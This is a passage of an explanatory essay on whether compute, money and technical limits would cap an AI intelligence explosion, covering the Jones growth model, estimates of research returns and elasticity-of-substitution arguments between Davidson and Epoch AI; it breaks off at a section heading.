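# Hardware, Money and Technical Limits as Constraints on an AI Intelligence Explosion

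## What an intelligence explosion is and what could slow one

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI at a rising rate. Designing and training AI systems is skilled intellectual work, and AI already does a good part of it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase by May 2026. If AI systems come to do nearly all of this work, each generation could help build a better one, and the gaps between generations could shrink. But the work also needs chips, electricity, money, data and time, and a shortage of any of these might slow or stop the process.

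The argument goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

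That conclusion needs a further premise. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of Good's argument, Chalmers (2010) calls it the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. This thesis could be false. If a 10% gain in one generation led to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would keep rising but level off about 21% above where it began.

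### The feedback loop

Current versions of the argument mostly concern algorithms. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI systems could do every research job at an AI company while the stock of chips stayed the same. The loop would run like this:

1. The company runs many copies of its AI system as researchers. They propose changes to the training method, write the code, run tests and keep whatever works.
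2. Those changes raise algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computation a given level of capability requires. Efficiency doubles when the requirement halves.
3. The company spends the saving. Its chips can now run roughly twice as many AI researchers, or it can put the freed computation into training a more capable one.
4. The larger or abler research staff looks for the next change.

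Gains of this kind have been large even without much help from AI. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months.

A working loop does not guarantee an explosion, because research has diminishing returns. People find the easy improvements early, and later ones take more effort. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. The loop speeds up only if each gain in efficiency adds enough research effort to more than offset the rising difficulty. The acceleration is self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers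 or chips.

### Software, chip design and chip production

AI researchers could improve three different things, and the resulting loops run at very different speeds.

In the software loop just described, a better training method is only information, so a company can apply it at once to the chips it already has. The slow steps are experiments and training runs, and a full training run takes months. An explosion driven by better algorithms alone, with a fixed stock of chips, is called a software intelligence explosion.

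In the chip-design loop, AI systems design chips that do more computation per dollar or per watt. An older argument, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion, relies on this loop. It assumes that processor speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that the designers are AI systems running on those processors. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. This calculation counts only design time. If each new design also needs a year of manufacturing, testing and installation, every doubling takes at least a year, however fast the designers think.

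The chip-production loop increases the number of chips. AI systems, and eventually robots, would help build more chip plants, more of the machines used in them, and more power stations and data centres. This is heavy construction with long supply chains, so each turn of the loop takes years. It also needs funding, which may come from AI itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which more capable AI raises a company's revenue, or the output of a whole economy, and the extra income pays for more compute. They expect this economic loop to be slower than the loop through algorithms.

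In practice the three would overlap. Companies will keep buying chips while their algorithms improve, and the stock of chips is assumed to be fixed only to isolate what software could do alone. Eth and Davidson point out that dropping this assumption makes an explosion more likely.

### What AI companies use their chips for

"Compute", the usual word for computing power, covers three activities that draw on the same chips.

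Training compute produces a model that the company then puts to use. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, which ChatGPT users could choose in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and spending, estimates that the training run used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for three to five and a half months.

Experimental compute is the computing power researchers use to test ideas. For example, a team might test a stricter filter for web text by training two small models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered, and comparing their scores. Most models trained for such tests are never released.

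Inference compute is the computing power used to run trained models. A chatbot uses a little of it to shorten an email, and an AI system uses it to write code for a research team. A population of AI systems doing research would therefore run on inference compute.

The final training runs for released models take up a small part of research compute budgets. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and $1.8 billion on inference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of the $5 billion. They find shares of 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other exploration. Experiments leave chips idle more often than big training runs do, so final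 runs probably make up a somewhat larger share of the computation performed than of the spending. The split has shifted since 2024. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

If AI researchers become abundant while the chips for their experiments do not, the pace of research depends largely on whether the two inputs are complements or substitutes. Bakers and ovens are complements, since a bakery with one oven gains little from a tenth baker. Trains and buses are substitutes, since a traveller can take one instead of the other. Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. AI researchers could substitute for experimental compute if careful thought let them run fewer or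 smaller tests. If every promising idea needs a large test, the inputs are complements and the scarce one limits how fast research can go. Anthropic already has a small bottleneck of this kind, because its AI systems now write code faster than people can review it.

### Three candidate constraints

Hardware supply is the most obvious constraint. Chips, memory, electricity and data centres take time to produce, and better software cannot create them directly. Anthropic describes a future in which chip fabrication, grid expansion or the bandwidth between chips limits AI progress. It also expects that if AI systems ever build their successors unaided, the pace will depend on how much compute is available or how quickly the systems find efficiencies.

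Money and chip supply are separate constraints, since a company can have enough of one and too little of the other. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. If that spending tripled every year, it would reach $1.35 trillion in 2029. Capital spending on AI by all companies combined is only now approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes.

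The remaining candidates are technical limits, which would hold even for a company with unlimited funds and a full warehouse:

- Physics bounds how much computation a given amount of energy and time can yield.
- Some work is sequential. A training run proceeds step by step, and extra chips shorten it only up to a point.
- Data may run short, above all for skills that AI systems can learn only from slow events in the world. Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from better data and how much came from methods that make do with less of it.
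- Ideas may get harder to find faster than AI researchers multiply.

People could also decide to stop. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of motivation or active prevention. Both depend on choices and politics, so they could be obstacles even if every input were plentiful.

### What a constraint can do

Showing that a constraint exists settles less than it may seem to, because a constraint can have any of four effects.

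- It can prevent an explosion. Even with AI doing all the research, each round of improvement takes as long as the previous one, or longer.
- It can delay the start. If the supply of chips grows slowly, companies may need extra years to train the first system that can take over research, but the loop could then run at full strength.
- It can cap the speed. Progress accelerates to some multiple of its old rate and stays there. If no training run can take less than a month, a company that trains one generation after another gets at most twelve a year.
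- It can cap how far the explosion goes. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model involves two necessary steps of equal cost, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that step free would double overall efficiency, and there the gains would end.

A constraint can therefore be severe without preventing an explosion. Even with the one-month floor on training runs, for example, a company that now needs six months per generation could speed up sixfold. A sceptic who thinks a chip shortage would prevent an explosion has to argue that the shortage would limit progress from the start and that AI researchers could not find ways to need fewer chips.

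Eth and Davidson accept that two obstacles would slow a software intelligence explosion, the fixed compute for experiments and the months that each training run takes. But better algorithms have in the past reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need, so a software intelligence explosion might itself weaken both obstacles. This depends on how companies use the compute this frees up, since a company that puts it all into larger models will still wait months for each one. In a research note, two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, list several ways in which an acceleration could stall, including shortages of data and of each kind of compute, but they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

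### Take-off speed and the disputed vocabulary

Take-off speed is how fast AI improves once AI does most of the research. Authors often state it as the number of years of normal progress made in one year. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports a recent estimate by METR that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two.

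Such a multiple should be stated with a duration, because a month of progress at ten times the normal rate amounts to less than a year of normal progress. A multiple also doesn't show what caused the acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* recounts some critics' point that the company's spending on compute has grown faster still.

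Other researchers measure take-off by growth in the world economy. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects several such tests. In one, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, a take-off counts as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Economic tests could detect a take-off long after it starts in AI laboratories, because AI might become very good at improving algorithms well before it is good at most other jobs.

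The phrase "recursive self-improvement" causes more confusion because people use it to mean different things. According to the METR note, some people, including Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement. Others, including Lambert (2026) in *Lossy self-improvement*, reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Lambert thinks self-improvement is real but will not lead to a fast take-off. Anthropic uses the phrase for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist quoted in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, would also require the system to be able to enhance its own hardware. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found the same vocabulary applied to everything from systems that revise their own answers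 to systems that conduct AI research. A company could therefore have recursive self-improvement today in Musk's sense and be years away from it in Bentley's. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues avoid the phrase and instead ask whether an acceleration would be self-sustaining.

Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" in a stricter sense, reserving it for AI capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. The broader usage requires only that the rate of improvement keep rising for a while. Chalmers grants that relativity and quantum mechanics, as now understood, rule out the infinite version, but he sees little reason to think that human intelligence is near the physical limits, so a finite explosion could still greatly increase AI capabilities.

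## Growth models: when AI research can feed itself on fixed hardware

Most formal work on a software intelligence explosion starts from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain productivity growth in a whole economy. The model describes a race between growing research effort and the rising difficulty of research.

### The Jones model

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the model as one equation:

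growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

A is the level of technology, here algorithmic efficiency. I is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much faster discoveries come when more researchers work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. When λ is below 1, the speedup is smaller because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage rate at which the same team can improve it.

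With human researchers, I depends on hiring. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, I rises in proportion to A, because the number of AI researchers the chips can run is proportional to efficiency. Replacing I with A makes the growth rate of efficiency proportional to A^λ ÷ A^β, or A^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises over time only if λ is larger than β, meaning that the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate, and if r is below 1, that rate falls.

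With β = 1, five doublings of efficiency (a 32-fold gain) double the growth rate if r is 1.2, since 32^0.2 = 2, and halve it if r is 0.8. If the first doubling takes nine months, the sixth would take four and a half months at r = 1.2 and eighteen months at r = 0.8. But the first five together would take almost three years at r = 1.2 and about five years at r = 0.8, so an observer might struggle for quite a while to tell the two apart. The divergence is even slower with a smaller β. At β = 0.5, the growth rate needs ten doublings to change by the same factor.

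Eth and Davidson illustrate the two outcomes with imaginary AI researchers that each write one paper a month. There is one researcher at the start, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, or two months. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total if the pattern continued. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, because each doubling takes more papers than the last. With λ = 1, r is 0.63 in the first case and 1.71 in the second.

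The ratio r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so researchers can estimate it from the history of human research.

If r is below 1, progress can't sustain its own acceleration, but it can still be fast. Eth and Davidson work through a case with r = 0.7 in which efficiency is already doubling every month when AI takes over all research. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, and efficiency still rises about 30-fold in a little under a year. An r above 1 cannot last forever, because efficiency has physical limits and r has to fall towards zero as software approaches them.

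Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also finds a threshold of 1, using a different model. Burtsev takes the extra research productivity that a small improvement feeds back into AI research and divides it by the rate at which research is getting harder. Small improvements grow from one generation of AI to the next if this ratio is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. In the simplest version, more staff or more chips speed up progress without changing the ratio, so rapid progress alone is poor evidence that AI research is feeding itself. The time needed to build each new system also limits growth, because a small advantage can multiply by at most this ratio per development cycle, however fast the research. A ratio of 1.2, for example, allows at most 20% growth per cycle.

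Burtsev's model also allows for several companies that learn from one another. For example, two companies might each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's. Neither company's loop would sustain itself alone, but the combined ratio of 1.1 would be enough. Estimates for a single company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

### Estimates of r

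When technology grows at a steady rate, the Jones equation implies that r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. The simplest way to estimate r is to measure these two growth rates.

For the economy as a whole, r is far below 1, and with returns that low, automated research would slow down quickly. Erdil and colleagues calculated r using data from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on whether ideas are getting harder to find. Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year while research effort grew by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27. Bloom's team had estimated 0.32, and a fuller statistical model gives 0.25.

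Erdil and colleagues put little trust in these figures. Bloom's team measured research effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of male college graduates, which is a rough proxy. Productivity and research effort also rose so closely together that 67 years of data contain about as much information on the separate values of λ and β as three independent observations. The data do not rule out λ = 0, which would mean that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Anyone who uses the ratio therefore needs other grounds for believing that research drives productivity. That belief is reasonable, but the precise value of r remains in doubt.

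Software has improved much faster than the economy, and estimates of r for it are higher. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, from 2013 to 2024. They converted gains in its playing strength into equivalent increases in computing speed, counting about 99 rating points as one doubling of efficiency. For AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compared efficiency gains with the number of research papers published in each field. They made a separate estimate from OpenAI's staff and computing budget.

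| Source | Field and measure of effort | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, citing Epoch AI | Image recognition, number of researchers | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition, number of papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, number of papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, OpenAI's staff and compute | about 0.96 | not given |

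The range for chess is a 95% interval and the others cover 90%. Only the paper-based estimate for language models stays above 1 throughout.

The OpenAI figure depends heavily on what counts as research effort. Ho and Whitfill assume that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Over the same period, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. Compute takes roughly two thirds of the research budget, so they give its growth a two-thirds weight. Measured this way, research effort grew slightly faster than efficiency, so r is just below 1.

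Eth and Davidson lean towards higher values. They cite central estimates of 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. They then adjust upwards because most estimates cover only training efficiency, leaving out gains from better prompting and fine-tuning, and from entirely new capabilities. They think each of these two sources could as much as double r. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4, which they lower to 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips and an explosion on fixed hardware would not involve one. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the final range includes both outcomes.

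Ho and Whitfill list reasons why the true value of r could be higher or lower than their estimates. Counting only papers on language leaves out work in other fields that language models use. Residual connections, for example, owe much to earlier work on computer vision. Counting only a company's own staff and compute similarly leaves out academic research. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort inside AI companies, so including it would raise r. For output, they have only an average rate of efficiency growth and have to assume that the rate was constant.

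Fixed compute for experiments has a large effect in the opposite direction. Suppose that research effort depends on both researchers and experimental compute, with compute accounting for two thirds of the effect. Doubling the number of AI researchers while experimental compute stays fixed then raises research effort by only 26%. Ho and Whitfill show that r has to be cut to a third in this version of the model. The estimate of 1.89 for language models becomes 0.63, and all the other estimates also fall below 1.

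The full cut applies only if better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need. If the compute needed for a useful experiment fell as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher, both inputs would grow together and r would need no cut. The size of the cut also depends on how far researchers can replace experimental compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this substitution from company records.

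The equation itself also has problems. Jones designed it for economies in which researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion might multiply the number of researchers by a thousand. The equation has no limit on how much work can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers it would allow any amount of progress in five minutes, even though real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. It also treats better AI as equivalent to more AI, but as Ho and Whitfill point out, infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve very little.

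### Measuring the loop before full automation

The basic condition applies to a company where AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a version for when humans still do part of it, and fill in numbers from current AI systems.

They split the loop into three links and describe the strength of each by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of the three exceeds 1:

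return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

As before, r is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and they estimate that staff and experimental compute have grown about as fast.

To link efficiency to capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. They define capability as the exponential of this score, so each additional point is the same proportional gain in capability. Across past models, the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute is about 6.5. If better algorithms help in the same way as more compute, the same elasticity applies to algorithmic efficiency. One point on the index then corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

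When r equals 1, progress slows unless research effort grows at least as fast as efficiency. An AI system that scores one point higher than its predecessor embodies about 15% more efficiency, so it must increase research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would just sustain itself if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

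Cunningham and colleagues compare two dates to see how close companies are. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages about 9% per point, compounded. To average 15%, the gain would have had to be roughly tenfold.

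The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain, and faster engineering does not speed up research as a whole by the same factor, because research also needs compute. But the latest gains may be worth more than 9% per point, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration was not self-sustaining over this period but could soon become so.

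The threshold is also sensitive to r. If r were 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central value for language models, the threshold would drop to about 8% per point, and the estimated 9% would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of development is included, which would lower the threshold further. But OpenAI's use of AI for its own coding has grown rapidly in recent times, which suggests that research effort is now growing faster than threefold. That would reduce r and raise the threshold.

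A cross-check using spending also suggests that the loop was still weak. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers reflects how much they contribute to research. Multiplying this share by a factor for the value of better models gives the gain in research effort per index point. Older studies estimate that factor at between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would need to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold, and at 0.15 no share would quite be enough. AI companies do not publish the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

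The calibration assumes that a gain in algorithms is interchangeable with a gain in training compute. This may fail when hardware is fixed, because many past algorithms have worked better at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms then help only until efficiency catches up with compute, after which progress stops until the company has more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because their budgets kept growing. If compute stopped growing, they might look for improvements that work within a fixed budget, as some academic groups already do.

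Cunningham and colleagues also model an additional loop, in which better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to run finished AI systems, so the same chips supply more AI labour. This loop could lead to acceleration even if the main loop is too weak to do so alone. Current evidence for it is weak. METR had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model, and their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, much sooner than it does for humans.

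### Why capability and efficiency both have to improve

In the simplest Jones model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

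Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of inference compute. The tasks are complements, and the numbers of human researchers and chips stay fixed.

If only efficiency improves, AI becomes extremely cheap to run on the tasks it can do, but humans still have to do the rest. With Tadepalli's central value for the elasticity of substitution, σ = 0.61, and half of all tasks automated, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be several hundredfold. The limit rises as AI takes over more tasks, but it has to rise fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research.

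Now suppose only capability improves. AI can do more of the tasks, but the chips supply the same amount of AI labour, spread over more kinds of work. If a company has 100 human researchers and its chips can do the work of 1,000 more, its research capacity can never exceed 1,100, however many tasks AI learns to do. With its workforce fixed, its progress slows as the problems get harder.

In this model, a software intelligence explosion therefore requires two ratios, both similar to r, to exceed 1. The efficiency ratio is the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability ratio is the number of times the ceiling imposed by human-only tasks doubles for the same increase in effort. The smaller ratio determines whether progress accelerates in the long run.

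Tadepalli's central value for capability is 3.45. The calculation starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. This has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. The calculation also depends on how research work divides between short and long tasks. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. That estimate is fragile because it depends on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, none of them longer than 18.5 hours. Long research projects might not follow the same pattern.

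The central value for the efficiency ratio is only 1.07. Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading AI companies grow almost as fast, about 2.4-fold. A reduction of about 6% would bring the ratio down to 1.

The efficiency estimate averages four very different sources. Half the weight goes to the falling price of reaching a given score on graduate-level science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware. This source implies a 3.2-fold gain per year. Studies of training efficiency give gains of about 2.7-fold for language models and 2.5-fold for image recognition. The remaining study counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, and implies a gain of just 9% a year. Without it, the efficiency ratio would rise to about 1.26. If it alone were right, the ratio would be about 0.1, and an explosion on fixed hardware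 could not happen. The study is not decisive, because it concerns training rather than the cost of running AI, but the result depends heavily on which kinds of progress would continue without more compute.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from ranges that reflect the published evidence. In 49% of them, both ratios exceeded 1, so an explosion occurred. In 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. The reverse happened in 7%, and both fell short in the remaining 7%.

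The 49% is the share of simulations that meet both conditions, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose and on the model being right. A more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Better data on efficiency would also narrow the uncertainty most. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest gains.

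In the model, AI also never takes over every research task, and research judgement better than any human's counts only as higher efficiency on existing tasks. Both assumptions could understate the chance of an explosion. A larger omission has the opposite effect. The model includes only inference compute, not the compute that AI researchers would need for experiments and for training their successors, so shortages of either cannot slow progress in the simulations. Tadepalli's upper estimate for the growth of past research effort counts experimental compute as part of that effort. Using this estimate would by itself lower the central efficiency ratio from 1.07 to 0.80.

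## Theory of scarce inputs: how fixed compute could cap the pace of research

In most of the growth models above, AI researchers improve algorithms by thinking and writing code. In practice, nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method will beat the old one, so a team has to test it by training a model, which takes chips. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run their tests.

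A thousandfold increase in research labor is realistic. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such company's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level and cost about as much to run as they do now.

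Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) sets out the objection. Abundant AI labour could make experiments more efficient, but only up to a point. After that, progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow down, because ideas get harder to find and later discoveries need more experiments.

### The ceiling in the constant-elasticity model

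Economists put the same idea into a production function, a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. A common choice has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In an ordinary economy, Y is output, K is machines and buildings, and L is labour. For AI research, the symbols mean the following:

- Y is the pace of software progress, as a multiple of today's pace.
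- K is the compute available for research, with today's amount equal to 1.
- L is research labour, human or AI, with today's amount also equal to 1.
- α is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. Davidson sets it at 0.5, so compute and labour count equally.
- ρ describes how easily labour can replace compute. It converts to the elasticity of substitution through σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means that σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements.

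Now let labour grow without limit while compute stays at 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, because a huge number raised to a negative power is a tiny fraction. Only the compute term remains, and with equal weights the pace approaches

Y = 0.5^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

No amount of labour can push research past this ceiling. At ρ = −1 the ceiling is twice today's pace, at −0.4 it is about 6 times, and at −0.2 it is 32 times. At ρ = 0 there is no ceiling, because the formula becomes the square root of K × L, so a hundred times the labour always gives ten times the pace.

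When the ceiling on the pace of research is low, the first large increases in labour bring research most of the way to it. With ρ = −0.4 and ten times the labour, L^ρ is about 0.40. Its average with compute's 1 is 0.70, and raising that to the power −2.5 gives about 2.4 times the original pace. A hundred times the labour gives 3.9 times the pace and a thousand times gives 4.9, so the last tenfold increase speeds research up by only a quarter.

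The table shows the pace of progress for different amounts of labour, with compute fixed and equal weights.

| ρ | σ | 10× labour | 100× labour | 1,000× labour | 100,000× labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 316 | none |

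The ceiling depends a good deal on α, which Davidson treats as a detail. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, α equals the share spent on compute, which Ho and Whitfill put at about two thirds. Raising α to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 8 at ρ = −0.2, and from 6 to about 3 at ρ = −0.4. Assuming equal weights is therefore fairly generous to the case for an explosion.

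The ceiling is also proportional to K. A company that doubles its research compute doubles the fastest pace it could ever reach.

Scarce compute also changes the condition for an explosion. In the basic growth model, progress accelerates if r, the return to research, exceeds 1. Whitfill and Wu show that with fixed compute, this is enough only when σ is above 1. At σ = 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1, which is why Ho and Whitfill cut their estimates of r to a third. When σ is below 1, extra AI labour eventually adds almost nothing, and acceleration can continue indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a human team of constant size could then set off an explosion without AI.

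### Epoch AI's figure from manufacturing

Davidson was answering Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution, for AI research, so it used one for labour and capital in US manufacturing, which the economists Oberfield and Raval put at 0.7 in 2014. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43, which Davidson rounds to −0.4, so the ceiling would be five or six times today's pace.

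Epoch AI went further and argued that an acceleration driven by software alone would die out before efficiency had risen tenfold. Davidson was unsure where this figure came from, but the formula can give a similar one. Suppose that AI labour starts equal to the human labour it replaces and then grows in step with efficiency. With equal weights, 1% more labour at first gives 0.5% more research effort, and this response weakens as labour becomes abundant. Progress keeps speeding up only while the response multiplied by r is above 1. If r is 3, progress stops speeding up when the response falls to a third, which at σ = 0.7 happens once efficiency has risen fivefold. If r is 2 or less, progress never speeds up.

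Epoch AI also expected a bottleneck because, among the kinds of software it had examined, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* suggests that the two could be linked because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms, some of which turn out to be more efficient. The match between the growth rates is only suggestive, because rising investment in AI would have increased staff, compute and progress together. Epoch AI accepts that it can't show how far compute and labour are complements.

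The other observation was that researchers had already automated much of their programming and laboratory work without an explosion in scientific progress. This is consistent with research tasks being complements. It is weaker evidence about compute, since the tasks that still needed humans could also have held research back. Epoch AI calls all this evidence low-quality and doesn't rule out a σ of 1 or more, but it treats a software intelligence explosion as unlikely by default.

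### From factories to AI research

Davidson's most general reply is that the manufacturing estimates come from conditions too unlike an intelligence explosion. Economists typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by about a factor of two, but an explosion on fixed hardware would change the ratio of labour to compute by several orders of magnitude. As far as Davidson knows, economists favour the constant-elasticity formula for its convenient mathematics, and nobody has tested it over such a range.

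This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 0.7, but it doesn't show that the true value for AI research is higher. A factory that doubles its workforce can add a night shift, but if it had a thousand times as many workers and the same machines, most of them would be idle. Substitution might well get harder outside the range economists have observed. Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a formula because the right one depends on how much intelligence helps research and on how AI systems differ from people. They would rather measure directly how much research effort rises when AI capability rises.

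A more specific reply is that most studies measure how output responds within about a year, while studies over longer periods find values of ρ closer to 0. Charles Jones, whose growth model appeared above, suggested in 2003 that this is because firms can't do much with a sudden influx of workers but eventually invent production methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks, so that the long-run value would apply almost at once.

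The historical parallel is imperfect because economies have mostly accumulated more capital per worker over the long run, whereas an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would leave each researcher with far less compute. Finding ways to do research with fewer experiments might also require experiments.

Davidson uses an extreme case to show that a ceiling on the pace of research can't hold in the limit. With infinitely many AI researchers, some could work through a neural network's calculations in their heads, and the company would need no compute for the experiment. He doesn't think this is practical. On a fixed stock of chips, it would use more compute than it saved, because the AI researchers run on chips too, and simulating a network by reasoning would take far more computation than running it.

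### Better researchers as well as more of them

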